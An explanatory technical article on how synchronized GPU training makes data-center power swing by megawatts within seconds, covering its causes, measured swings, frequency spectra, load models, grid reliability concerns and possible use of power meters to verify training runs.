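# Power Oscillations in Data Centers from Synchronized AI Training

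## What happens to a data center's power during a large training run?

Power oscillations in AI data centers are fast rises and falls in electricity demand that occur when thousands of chips train one model in step. The chips compute and wait at the same time, so the changes in their power draw add up, and the whole building's demand can move by megawatts in about a second. Operators first noticed the effect in 2023, when the first very large training clusters came online, according to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026). Grid engineers care about it because they have to keep supply matched to demand at every moment. A smaller group of researchers is interested because the swings may show someone outside the building that a training run is under way.

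*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on its Llama 3 language models, contains an early public account. Meta trained the largest model, which has 405 billion parameters, on up to 16,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that each carry out a very large number of arithmetic operations at once. The paper names three occasions when all the GPUs may change their power draw together: when they are waiting for a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's state) to finish, when they are waiting for collective communications, in which they combine their results, and when the whole job starts up or shuts down. These changes can cause instant fluctuations "on the order of tens of megawatts". The paper does not include a power trace (a record of power draw over time) for these fluctuations or break them down by cause.

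Some causes occur much more often than others. Collective communication happens in every training iteration, the cycle in which the GPUs process a batch of data, combine their results and update the model. Checkpoints are less frequent. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025) includes a trace from another model's training in which GPU power holds steady while the model trains and drops quickly whenever the software saves a checkpoint.

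Estimates of how long such a dip lasts differ. Uptime Institute puts it at tens of seconds, while *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025) puts it at a few milliseconds. A few milliseconds is hard to believe for Llama 3 405B if the GPUs wait for the checkpoint to be written. At two bytes per parameter, the model alone takes up 810 gigabytes. Meta's storage system could sustain 2 terabytes per second, so writing the model would take about 0.4 seconds, and the rest of the checkpoint would add to that.

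Starts and stops are common. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days of training, between eight and nine a day, and a single failed GPU could force the entire job to restart.

### Checking the figure

A watt (W) is a unit of power, the rate at which something uses energy. A kilowatt is a thousand watts and a megawatt (MW) is a million. Chip makers rate each GPU's continuous power draw as its thermal design power (TDP), which was 700 W for Meta's H100s. The largest configuration in the Llama 3 paper had 16,384 GPUs, so the chips alone would draw about 11.5 MW at full TDP.

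The servers that hold the GPUs also contain processors, memory and fans. The manufacturer rates a comparable server with eight H100s at 10.2 kW. Meta's job needed 2,048 servers, for a combined rating of 20.9 MW. A 20 MW swing would therefore require every server to drop from its maximum rating to nearly zero at the same instant.

*Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports the power draw of one eight-H100 server at Brookhaven National Laboratory. The server drew a median of 7.92 kW while training a model built on Llama 2 and 1.86 kW when idle. A stress test of its GPUs and CPUs together peaked at 8.48 kW. The table below scales these numbers to Meta's job and to the full cluster that housed it, which had 24,576 GPUs in eight groups of 3,072.

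| Basis | One server | 16,384 GPUs | 24,576 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs only, at TDP | 5.6 kW | 11.5 MW | 17.2 MW |
| Full server rating | 10.2 kW | 20.9 MW | 31.3 MW |
| Measured while training | 7.92 kW | 16.2 MW | 24.3 MW |
| Measured when idle | 1.86 kW | 3.8 MW | 5.7 MW |
| Fall from training to idle | 6.06 kW | 12.4 MW | 18.6 MW |

A complete stop of the Llama 3 job would therefore have reduced power draw by about 12 MW. That matches "tens of megawatts" only loosely, and it requires nearly the whole load to change at once, as at a start or a stop. Waiting for communication probably caused a smaller change, because GPUs that are exchanging data draw more power than idle ones, and a server's fans have little time to slow down. The estimate is also limited because Latif and colleagues tested a single server, of a different make from Meta's, and read its power once a minute. Their measurements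 show the difference between working and idle power but can't show a dip that lasts half a second.

Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) independently estimate a similar swing in *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters*. They assume that an H100's power draw falls from 700 W to about 100 W, and divide the difference by 0.9 to account for electricity lost on the way to the chip. This gives a swing in grid demand of 667 W per GPU, or 10.9 MW for 16,384 GPUs. The total is a little below the figure from the metered server, as expected, because the calculation leaves out the rest of the server.

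The site's capacity is also consistent with the swing reported in the Llama 3 paper. According to Meta's *Training large language models at scale* (2024), the company built two 24,000-GPU clusters and trained the largest Llama 3 model on one of them. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report 30 MW of capacity for the computing equipment in such a cluster. That is 1,250 W per GPU, almost exactly the server rating divided by eight, so it appears to be a planning figure rather than a measured draw. Meta (2025) later wrote that it had sized each cluster to use all the power available in one building, "typically low 10s of megawatts". The reported swing is thus about as large as the building's entire supply. However, the Llama 3 paper mentions "tens of thousands of GPUs", more than the 16,000 used for training, so it may refer to the full cluster or its successors.

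Meta later emptied five data centers and assembled a cluster of 129,000 H100s. At Chaudhary and colleagues' figure of a 667 W swing per GPU, the power draw of one job running on the whole cluster could swing by 86 MW. Meta's Prometheus cluster, under construction in 2025, has a planned capacity of 1 gigawatt (1,000 MW).

### Training and serving

Data centers also run finished models for users, which engineers call inference, or serving. The chips may be the same, but the demand has a different shape. Mughees, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, describe training as a load that looks firm from hour to hour. Thousands of GPUs run near rated power for days or months. The large variation happens within seconds, when software idles much of the fleet at once and facility power falls toward a floor of 20–25% before recovering just as quickly. (The Brookhaven server's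 idle draw was 23% of its training draw, which agrees.)

When a data center serves models to users, which is called inference, its power demand rises and falls with usage over the day and the week. On short timescales demand is irregular, because requests arrive at random and nobody knows in advance how much computation each will take. A burst on one server tends to coincide with a lull on another. Uptime Institute states that inference does not create electrical patterns like those of training. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues are more cautious. They expect the serving of large reasoning models, which can spread over many servers that have to communicate, to look increasingly like training, though with smaller effects on the grid.

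### From the chip to the grid

The size of a swing depends on where one measures it. Chips run at roughly 1 volt, and because power is voltage times current, a 5 kW load at that voltage needs 5,000 amperes. Carrying that much current across a building would be impractical, so electricity travels at higher voltages and steps down in stages. *How AI Load Swings Reduce Datacenter Power Conversion Efficiency* (Joshi, Alenezi and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical route. A transformer lowers the utility's 35,000 volts to 415 or 480. The current then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a converter with batteries that supplies power during short outages. It reaches the rack, the cabinet that holds the servers, as 240-volt alternating current. Power supplies there convert it to direct current at 400 volts and then at about 50, and regulators beside the chip lower it to 1 volt.

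Each stage wastes some energy as heat. Mughees and colleagues give losses of 2–3% for distribution within the site, 2–4% for the UPS, 4–6% for the rack power supplies and 8–12% for the regulators next to the chip. After the first three stages, between 87% and 92% of the power from the utility reaches the GPU's circuit board, which supports the 0.9 that Chaudhary and colleagues assumed. A swing of 10 MW at the GPUs therefore appears as about 11 MW at the grid connection point, where the facility's supply meets the utility's network, unless batteries or capacitors in the rack, the UPS or the wider site absorb it.

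The GPUs share their power supply with the cooling system and with the server's processors, memory and fans. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, reports that GPUs account for more than half of the power that designers provide for each server. Operators express the cooling overhead as power usage effectiveness, the energy the whole facility uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. At a ratio of 1.1 to 1.2, a 30 MW cluster takes 33 to 36 MW from the grid. Chillers take ten seconds or more to respond, according to Chaudhary and colleagues, so cooling raises the average power draw but barely changes the fast swings.

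Newer racks draw more power. Meta's Llama 3 racks held two servers each and drew about 20 kW at full rating, while one rack of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system draws 190 to 230 kW, according to Mughees and colleagues. Choukse and colleagues note that data center GPUs may also exceed their TDP for around 50 milliseconds, provided their average power over a full second stays within it.

### Frequency and the spectrum

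Frequency is how often something repeats, measured in hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. Grid voltage alternates at 60 Hz in North America and 50 Hz in Europe. The swings from AI training are separate, much slower changes in how much power the data center draws. One cycle of a 1 Hz swing lasts as long as 50 or 60 cycles of the grid's voltage.

Suppose a facility repeatedly draws 20 MW for half a second, then 10 MW for half a second. Its power over time is a 1 Hz square wave. A spectrum shows how strongly the power varies at each frequency. To calculate the strength at one frequency, software multiplies the power record by a sine wave at that frequency and averages the result over the whole record. It repeats this with the sine wave shifted by a quarter of a cycle, so that the starting moment makes no difference. If the load has a component at that frequency, the products reinforce one another.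 Otherwise, positive and negative products cancel, more completely in a longer record. The steady repetition therefore appears as a tall, narrow peak called a spectral line. Its width in hertz is roughly one divided by the length of the record in seconds, so five minutes of data give a line about 0.003 Hz wide.

A square wave has corners, which one sine wave can't reproduce, so smaller lines appear at multiples of the main frequency. These are the harmonics. In Chaudhary and colleagues' model of a training load, the line at $n$ times the main frequency has the amplitude

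$$A_n = \frac{2\,\Delta P}{n\pi}\,\left|\sin(n\pi d)\right|$$

where $\Delta P$ is the gap between high and low power and $d$ is the share of each cycle that the load spends at high power. For a 10 MW gap and one cycle per second, the formula gives these amplitudes:

| Frequency | High power half the time | High power 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Hz | 6.4 MW | 3.7 MW |
| 2 Hz | 0 | 3.0 MW |
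| 3 Hz | 2.1 MW | 2.0 MW |
| 4 Hz | 0 | 0.9 MW |
| 5 Hz | 1.3 MW | 0 |

Both columns describe a load that swings by 10 MW, but the peak at the main frequency is about 40% lower when the GPUs compute for most of the cycle. The height of a peak alone therefore does not give the size of the swing. In real traces, the peak at the main frequency is also lowered because power during communication stays above idle, the time per iteration varies a little, and equipment may round off the corners of the waveform.

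Of the causes Meta named, only collective communication produces a narrow peak near 1 Hz in the frequency spectrum of the power draw, because it recurs with every iteration. The peak's frequency is the number of iterations per second. A job that shuts down once causes a single large step in power, which spreads its energy across many frequencies and so produces no peak, even if it is the largest swing of the day. In a production trace that Choukse and colleagues analyzed, most of the energy lay between 0.2 and 3 Hz.

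### An engineering problem and a possible source of evidence

On May 4, 2026, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the continent's grid, issued a Level 3 alert on large computing loads, with seven actions that registered companies must carry out. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) attributes the alert to sudden drops in demand by large customers and to "significant oscillations that occur in seconds", too fast for operators to respond to as they happen. A NERC document about the alert (2026) lists artificial intelligence training, cryptocurrency mining and traditional data centers among the loads concerned.

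The other interest comes from AI governance. If governments agree to limit or report large training runs, they will need a verifier, an outside party that can check what a facility is computing without relying on the operator's word. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, propose looking for the line at the cadence with a power meter that the operator doesn't control. The meter could be clamped onto an input cable of an existing building. So far they have tried this only on simulated power traces. The two interests conflict, because equipment that flattens the load to help the grid also weakens the line a verifier would look for.

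## Why do thousands of GPUs change power at the same moment?

GPUs training one model change power together because each needs the others' results before it can continue. In synchronous training, the usual method for large models, no GPU starts the next iteration until all have finished the current one.

### One training iteration

A neural network consists of layers of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the simplest arrangement, every GPU holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. Each iteration then has four steps.

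1. In the forward pass, the GPU runs its examples through the layers and produces predictions. Most of this work is multiplying large matrices, which keeps the arithmetic units busy and the power close to TDP.
2. In the backward pass, the GPU works back from the errors in those predictions and calculates gradients, which give the direction in which to adjust each parameter. This takes about twice as much arithmetic, again close to TDP.
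3. In the all-reduce, the GPUs sum or average their gradients over the network, so that every copy of the model gets the same update. The arithmetic units have little to do, and power falls.
4. In the update, each GPU adjusts its parameters. This step is short and consists mostly of moving numbers in and out of memory.

Choukse and colleagues write that power during communication can come close to idle. How close depends on the model. In *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud*, Patel, Choukse and colleagues (2024) recorded the power of eight Nvidia A100 GPUs every 100 milliseconds while fine-tuning three language models (further training of existing models on a smaller dataset). With the smallest model, RoBERTa, an iteration lasted about a second. Power dipped slightly halfway through, between the forward and backward passes, and fell further at the end, when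 all eight GPUs synchronized. At that point the GPUs drew 75% of TDP with RoBERTa, 50% with GPT-NeoX and 20%, their idle power, with Flan-T5.

Patel and colleagues measured a drop in GPU power during the exchange of gradients. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) instead describes a brief power spike at that point, which it attributes to the network being saturated. Network equipment may well draw more power then, but GPUs are the largest consumers in the server.

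### Overlap and waiting

Software can shorten the dip by sending data while the chips are still computing. The backward pass runs from the last layer to the first, so the last layers' gradients are ready early, and software can send them while the GPU calculates the rest. Power falls only during exposed communication, when the GPUs have nothing left to compute. Overlap can't remove the dip entirely, because the first layer's gradients aren't ready until the backward pass ends and the next iteration can't begin without them.

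The largest Llama 3 model doesn't fit on one GPU, so Meta's engineers spread its parameters over many. This splits the all-reduce into two operations. One sums the gradients and leaves each GPU with a portion of the result, and the other collects the parameters that a GPU needs for its next computation. Chu, Xie and colleagues (2025) report in *Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies* that the software overlapped all but the first collection and the last summation with other work.

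Meta also divided the layers into successive stages on different GPUs, which creates a second kind of gap. The later stages have nothing to do until the first examples reach them, and at the end of the iteration they run out of work first. As a share of computing time, the idle time is

$$\frac{p-1}{n\,v}$$

where $p$ is the number of stages, $n$ the number of small batches that pass through them in an iteration, and $v$ the number of separate blocks of layers on each GPU. Chu and colleagues report 12% idle time when each group of GPUs processed as many sequences as there were stages, and 5% when it processed twice as many. For the later stages these gaps fall around the boundary between iterations, so they should widen the same dip, with power falling stage by stage.

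GPUs spend much of their apparent communication time waiting for the slowest GPU. Chu and colleagues profiled Llama 3 jobs that trained on very long sequences across about 8,000 GPUs. The documents in these sequences varied in length, and the slowest GPU spent 1.44 times as long computing as the fastest. Exposed communication within groups of 16 GPUs took up 7.64% of the total time, and about two-thirds of that was spent waiting for the slowest member to join. The transfers took only about 2.6% of the total time, so a faster network could have removed at most about a third of the exposed communication.

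Faulty hardware has the same effect. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* notes that one slow GPU can slow down thousands of others while appearing to have only slow communications. Kimpson and colleagues cite evidence that overheating chips, busy processors and congested network links can cut a job's speed by tens of percent, for periods ranging from tens of seconds to hours.

GPUs that finish early drop their power early, so total power can fall more gradually than it recovers, because all the GPUs start to raise their power again once the exchange is complete. At the grid connection point, chips that switch a few milliseconds apart appear to switch together. A GPU can change its power within microseconds, but *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that its power supply holds the input current for one or two cycles of the grid's voltage. The facility's fastest ramps therefore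 take roughly 50 milliseconds.

### Adding up the chips

If all $N$ GPUs follow the same pattern, their combined power is

$$P(t) = N\left[P_{\text{idle}} + (P_{\text{peak}} - P_{\text{idle}})\,u(t)\right]$$

where $u(t)$ is utilization, from 0 for an idle chip to 1 for a fully busy one. Take 100,000 GPUs with an idle power of 100 W and a peak of 700 W. While they compute, $u$ is 1 and they draw 70 MW. If $u$ falls to one-sixth during the all-reduce, each GPU draws 200 W and the total is 20 MW. Each chip has dropped by 500 W and the job by 50 MW.

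The right value for $P_{\text{peak}}$ may be higher or lower than the TDP. *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (2026) warns against treating a chip's rating as a record of its power, and scales the rating by a measured utilization factor. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) reports that 22.1% of the GPUs in one cluster and 12.5% in another drew more than their 400 W TDP, with some reaching 600 W. Idle GPUs drew about 60 W.

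Now suppose that the same 100,000 chips fluctuate by the same 500 W, but independently. At any moment some are rising while others fall, and most of the changes cancel. The variances of independent fluctuations add, so the typical size of the total grows with the square root of $N$:

$$500\ \text{W} \times \sqrt{100{,}000} \approx 0.16\ \text{MW}$$

That is 316 times smaller than the synchronized swing. (Strictly, a load that switches between two levels 500 W apart has a standard deviation of at most 250 W. This halves both figures and leaves the ratio as it is.)

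Even slight coordination brings much of the swing back. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one chip's power and $\rho$ the correlation between any two chips, the standard deviation of the total is

$$\sigma\sqrt{N\left[1 + (N-1)\rho\right]}$$

If the correlation between the chips' power draws is 1%, the total power of the 100,000 chips fluctuates by about 5 MW in this example, a tenth as much as if they were perfectly synchronized. The smoothing described by the square-root rule therefore protects the grid only when the chips' power draws are almost uncorrelated.

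In ordinary cloud data centers, the power use of different servers is close to independent. *EasyRider* (2026) describes these data centers as running tens or hundreds of millions of small jobs, with software that staggers the starts over seconds, so total power changes over minutes or hours. There is some direct evidence that servers' power rises and falls together during training. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), the standard deviation of power during fine-tuning of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model grew linearly with the number of servers. If the servers had been independent, quadrupling their number would only have doubled it. However, the standard deviation covers the whole session, so it may include slower changes as well as the swing in each iteration.

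### Checkpoints, starts and crashes

The dip at the end of an iteration is regular and usually lasts less than a second. Other events interrupt the job for longer and can reduce $u$ to zero. In the example above, a complete stop would cut power by 60 MW instead of 50. According to *EasyRider*, a large cluster's load falls by 80–95% within fractions of a second, both in the regular dips and in the less predictable ones that come every few minutes with checkpoints, restarts and faults. For the regular dips, that is at least as deep as the deepest of the three that Patel and colleagues measured.

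*A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (Chaudhary, Bera and colleagues, 2026) simulates both timescales. In its model, an iteration typically takes 3 seconds, including about 0.55 seconds at idle power for the all-reduce. About every 20 minutes, the job also stops for 30 seconds to 3 minutes to write a checkpoint, and power falls to 40% of its running average. Checkpoints therefore take up 7.5% of the time. That seems too much for a well-run job, because Meta kept Llama 3 training productively for more than 90% of the time despite interruptions, which leaves little room for checkpoint pauses this long.

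When one GPU fails, the others continue to the next exchange and wait for data that never arrives. Meta's communication software detects such a stall and times out. The job then stops, reloads its last checkpoint and restarts, and all the GPUs draw more power at the same time. About nine in ten of the interruptions to Llama 3's training were unexpected, and GPU problems caused most of those.

A data center's power also changes as whole jobs come and go. For this slower variation, Chaudhary, Bera and colleagues replace utilization in the load formula with the number of busy servers:

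$$P(t) = N P_{\text{idle}} + N_{\text{busy}}(t)\,(P_{\text{busy}} - P_{\text{idle}})$$

They find that this term determines the peak demand and most of the minute-to-minute variation in a facility that runs many jobs. In a building that runs one giant job, the swing within each iteration matters far more.

### Ko and Zhu's load model

Real training power is less tidy than a repeating square wave. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, built a randomized version to feed into simulations of two North American grids. Each job has a cadence $f_0$, its number of iterations per second. Iteration $i$ lasts

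$$T_i = \frac{1}{f_0\,(1+\xi_i)}$$

where $\xi_i$ is a small random number, drawn afresh each time, that makes some iterations longer than others. The job spends a share $r_i$ of the iteration at high power and the rest at low power:

$$P_{\text{high}} = \hat{P}\,(1 + \Delta_{\text{high}} + \eta_{\text{high}}), \qquad P_{\text{low}} = \hat{P}\,(1 - \Delta_{\text{low}} + \eta_{\text{low}})$$

Here $\hat{P}$ is the nominal power while computing, the $\Delta$ terms shift the level of a whole phase, and the $\eta$ terms add rapid noise within it. A 100 MW job with a cadence of 1 Hz might draw about 100 MW for 0.7 seconds, then about 70 MW for 0.3 seconds, and these values would differ slightly in the next iteration.

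| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cadence | 0.5–1.5 Hz, constant for each job | Grid monitoring reports of oscillations near 1 Hz; the width of the range is a choice |
| Jitter in the cadence | Standard deviation of 10% | Measured variation in GPU utilization, as a stand-in |
| Share of time at high power | 55–80% | GPU profiling studies |
| Depth of the dip | 30% on average | Patel and colleagues |
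| Noise within a phase | 2–5% at high power, 1–3% at low power | Assumption that computing is noisier |
| Power of the main job, smaller training jobs and fine-tuning | 90%, 5% and 5% | "Educated estimate", after talks with developers |

The model also assumes that power changes instantly between phases and that most GPUs stay in step, so the facility's power behaves like that of one GPU scaled up. The same equations describe fine-tuning jobs, but with a lower frequency (0.3–0.7 Hz), longer high-power phases and a much deeper dip of 80%.

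The 30% dip for training is probably too shallow for many jobs. Power for Patel and colleagues' three models fell to 25%, 50% and 80% below TDP, an average of about 52%. The 30% figure is closer to their data from a production training cluster, where power changed by up to 37.5% of provisioned capacity within 2 seconds. But that capacity includes equipment other than GPUs, and Ko and Zhu already treat cooling and other steady loads separately.

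The cadence range doesn't cover every large job either. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, a word or piece of a word. Llama 3 405B used a batch of 16 million tokens for most of its training. According to Chu and colleagues, each of its 16,384 GPUs sustained 400 trillion operations per second. One iteration would then have taken

$$\frac{6 \times 405\times10^{9} \times 16\times10^{6}}{16{,}384 \times 400\times10^{12}} \approx 5.9\ \text{seconds}$$

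which is a cadence of 0.17 Hz, a third of the lowest value in Ko and Zhu's range. Chaudhary, Bera and colleagues allow iterations of 1 to 7.5 seconds, which would include it. Ko and Zhu say that users can change the parameters to suit other models and hardware, so this is a problem with the default values more than with the equations.

Jitter broadens the spectral line because small timing errors accumulate from one iteration to the next. Kimpson and colleagues calculate that the line's width becomes about $2\pi\sigma_\xi^2 f_0$, where $\sigma_\xi$ is the standard deviation of $\xi_i$. With 10% jitter and a 1 Hz cadence, the width is 0.06 Hz, roughly twenty times what a perfectly regular load would produce in a five-minute record. They adopted the model to study detection of the cadence, and added a slow drift in $f_0$ to represent hardware that stays slow for many iterations.

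Ko and Zhu could not check their simulated facility against a real one because operators keep such data private. The shape of its power draw resembled published traces, and researchers at Amazon Web Services and Meta said it matched what they had seen. These comparisons support the general pattern but don't establish how deep the dip is or how much the timing varies.

### Why serving has no steady cadence

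When a model answers a user, it first processes the whole prompt at once (prefill), then generates the answer one token at a time (decode). Prefill is short and intensive. Patel and colleagues found that it often pushed GPUs to their TDP or beyond, while decode drew less power, more steadily. A single server's power draw can therefore swing widely too.

Serving has no common clock because requests arrive at random. Decode proceeds in steps, but serving software adds and removes requests at every step, so the time per step keeps changing. Kimpson and colleagues therefore model decode as noise across a wide band of frequencies, and expect the fluctuations of $M$ independent copies of a model to grow only as $\sqrt{M}$. In the production clusters that Patel and colleagues measured, serving power changed by at most 9% of capacity within 2 seconds, about a quarter of the figure for training.

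This relies on the servers being independent. The simulated servers in *Smoothing the Ramp, Not the Peak* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) initially were not. The researchers simulated 10,000 servers by adding up randomly shifted pieces of 100 power recordings from a real GPU. Every recording began with a ramp of about 5 seconds, from 300 to 410 W. Because the random shifts all came from the same range, these ramps partly lined up, and in one case they added a spurious rise of 2.9 MW per minute to the simulated fleet's power. The effect the researchers wanted to measure was only 2–4 MW per minute. They corrected the error by discarding the first 8 seconds of each recording.

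*Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) predicts smaller power fluctuations from serving a model than from training one, even when the served model is spread over several servers, because each synchronized group contains fewer servers.

### Training with less synchrony

Asynchronous training addresses the cause directly by letting GPUs continue without waiting for the slowest one. Each GPU sends its gradients when they are ready and carries on with whatever version of the parameters it has. The drawback is that some gradients are computed from parameters that have since changed. Choukse and colleagues say that such methods have reduced accuracy and made training converge less well, but they give no figures. Training can also be partly asynchronous. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) tests jobs in which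 one group of GPUs generates answers while another trains on them, both with and without the groups waiting for each other. Separating the groups makes them less dependent on each other's timing, but the GPUs that train together still have to combine their gradients.

Operators could also stagger groups of GPUs. If two equal groups had the same cadence and ran half an iteration apart, their lines at that frequency would cancel. With $K$ evenly spaced groups, only the lines at multiples of $K$ times the cadence would remain. One synchronous job can't do this because its groups have to synchronize at every all-reduce. The operator would have to train several smaller models as separate jobs instead of one large model, and keep the jobs' cadences matched as hardware slows down and recovers.

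Operators can change how often power swings more easily than they can eliminate the swings. Chaudhary and colleagues point out in their resonance paper that using a larger batch, or processing several batches between updates, lengthens each iteration without new hardware. The power dips then come less often but are just as deep. Varying the amount of work from one iteration to the next spreads the oscillation over many frequencies, but it doesn't make the dips shallower either. In small-scale tests by Kimpson and colleagues, the extreme form of this variation required 93–267% more computation to reach the same result.

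Splitting one synchronous job across distant campuses doesn't by itself stagger their power swings. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* notes that every campus still follows the same iteration clock. The sites would have to train separately for many iterations between exchanges for their timing to drift apart. Two sites with 25 MW swings and unrelated timing would typically produce a combined swing of about 35 MW instead of 50 MW, but each local grid would still have to handle its own site's 25 MW swing. The copies of the model would also diverge between exchanges, so this approach, like asynchronous training, risks slower learning.

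## How large and how fast are the measured swings?

The most direct public measurement of a training swing comes from companies that run such jobs. In August 2025, Choukse and colleagues published power readings from a large production training job on racks of Nvidia's DGX H100 servers. Most of the energy in that trace was at frequencies between 0.2 and 3 Hz.

The job's cadence may have been steady despite that spread, because a steady cadence of 0.5 Hz would also produce harmonics at 1 Hz, 1.5 Hz, 2 Hz and so on. Elsewhere in the paper, the engineers write that GPU power may drop about once a second or only once every tens of seconds, depending on the size of the job.

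The paper doesn't give the number of GPUs, the size of the swing in megawatts or the sampling rate (which must have been at least six readings a second to capture 3 Hz), but one of its simulations offers a clue to the depth of the dips. When the engineers simulated the same job with every GPU kept at or above 90% of its TDP, it used 10.5% more energy. If that figure refers to the GPUs' own energy, their original average power was at least 0.9 / 1.105, or 81%, of TDP. If they also ran at exactly TDP between dips, dips to an idle power of 100 W would have taken up about an eighth of the time, and dips to half of TDP nearly a quarter.

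### A year of grid data from Virginia

The best grid-side record comes from Dominion Energy, the utility that serves much of Virginia. *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in July 2025, when a transmission line outage left one line to supply an area with many data centers. Power on the remaining line swung by 10–15 MW and repeatedly set off alarms at 90% of the line's thermal limit. The swings looked like a stability problem because losing a line weakens the grid, and Dominion had previously seen power converter controls become unstable on a weak grid.

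Recorders at four substations sampled voltage and current 4,800 times a second, and the engineers analyzed a version reduced to 30 readings a second. After the outage, the line's spectrum had new peaks at 0.40 Hz and its harmonics. The engineers compared the strength of these peaks across the local network and traced them to one of the two connections of a data center rated at 100 MW. The size of the swing alone couldn't show where it began, because the single supply line carried nearly all of it too. The engineers identified the data center as the source by checking how voltage and power moved relative to each other at those frequencies.

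Data from the whole day showed that the data center had been cycling before the line went out at about 18:05, and that its spectrum didn't change at that moment. The outage had only pushed the whole swing onto one line. The cycling had happened to pause shortly before the outage, so comparing the minutes before and after made the outage look like the cause. Farther upstream, the swing divided among several transformers and lines, and the four generators at the nearest power plant showed no response.

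The engineers also examined data going back to June 2024, when the connection first carried power. The load had behaved in several distinct ways, each lasting at least several days. From mid-June to early September 2024, its main frequency was 0.7 Hz, which never returned. The 0.4 Hz cycle appeared almost a year after the start. The most common frequency was 0.2 Hz. The peaks drifted continuously in December 2024 but stayed fixed in 2025.

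Mishra and colleagues do not say what the data center was computing. They inferred from the measurements that the pattern was a load duty cycle, and they report no confirmation from the customer. AI training would explain the pattern well. The cadence held for days and then changed, as one would expect when a different model or batch size replaces the last one. A 0.2 Hz cycle would mean five-second iterations, close to the 5.9 seconds calculated above for Llama 3 405B. The drifting peaks could come from a job whose iterations varied in length. But the evidence for training is circumstantial, because other periodic work could leave a similar record.

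The swing was also fairly small, at 10–15% of the site's rating. The paper doesn't report the total load at the time, so the swing may have been a larger share of the power in use. Shallow dips, a steady cooling load or unrelated work in the same building could each have kept the swing small.

### Statements and datasets

Some sources report larger swings but give no traces. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes swings of "tens or even hundreds of megawatts" at the scale of Oracle's cloud business, but its plots show GPU-level tests, one of them on a synthetic workload. Oracle runs the facilities, so it is in a position to know, but it names no site or job that anyone could check. Choukse and colleagues also write of tens or hundreds of megawatts. They cite a supplier's case study of xAI's 100,000-GPU Colossus cluster, not their own trace, for swings of tens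 of megawatts within one data center. Meta also gives its figure for Llama 3 without a trace.

The datasets that researchers can download come from smaller systems. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, provide power readings from Kestrel, a supercomputer at the US National Laboratory of the Rockies. The jobs include training and inference, use language models and image generators, and run on different numbers of servers. The dataset also contains power profiles for whole facilities, but a computer model generated those. *Short-Term Load Forecasting for AI-Data Center* (2025) uses eight months of GPU power data, recorded once a second, from an older dataset collected on MIT's Supercloud system.

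A meter must take more than two readings per cycle to identify a frequency, so each of these records can only show frequencies below half its sampling rate.

| Record | Measuring point | Readings | Highest visible frequency | Reported swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choukse and colleagues | H100 racks | Rate not given | At least 3 Hz | Size not given; mostly 0.2–3 Hz |
| Mishra and colleagues | Substations | 30 per second | 15 Hz | 10–15 MW at 0.40 Hz |
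| Vercellino and colleagues | Jobs on a supercomputer | 5 or 10 per second | 2.5 or 5 Hz | Varies by job |
| MIT Supercloud | GPUs | 1 per second | 0.5 Hz | Varies by job |
| Patel and colleagues | Eight A100 GPUs | 10 per second | 5 Hz | Dips of 25–80% of TDP, about 1 Hz for the smallest model |
| Latif and colleagues | One H100 server | 1 per minute | 0.008 Hz | None visible |

The Supercloud data can't show a 1 Hz training swing, however large. If the swing repeated exactly once per second, every reading would fall at the same point in the cycle and the power would look constant.

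### What the measuring point changes

Many sensors also average power over a short window before they report it. For a swing of frequency $f$, averaging over $T$ seconds multiplies the amplitude by

$$\left|\frac{\sin(\pi f T)}{\pi f T}\right|$$

The table gives the share of the amplitude that remains.

| Frequency | Averaged over 50 ms | Over 100 ms | Over 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 Hz | 100% | 100% | 94% |
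| 0.4 Hz | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| 1 Hz | 100% | 98% | 0 |
| 3 Hz | 96% | 86% | 0 |
| 10 Hz | 64% | 0 | 0 |

Choukse and colleagues report that Nvidia's data center GPUs can supply power and activity readings with a delay of 1 to 100 milliseconds, but that the reliable readings take 100 milliseconds. That is fast enough to measure swings near 1 Hz but too slow to follow the 50-millisecond peaks above TDP that occur each time computation restarts. Rack power supplies are usually designed to keep these peaks from reaching the rest of the building. A fast sensor on the chip may therefore record a higher maximum than either a slow sensor on the same chip or any meter outside the rack.

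Server power supplies impose 50-millisecond ramps on the facility. These affect the spectrum in much the same way as averaging a sudden step over 50 milliseconds, so the first column of percentages applies here too. At the grid connection point, the fundamental of a 1 Hz swing keeps almost all of its amplitude, and a 10 Hz component loses about a third. The ramps are still very steep by a utility's standards. A 10 MW change in 50 milliseconds is 200 MW per second.

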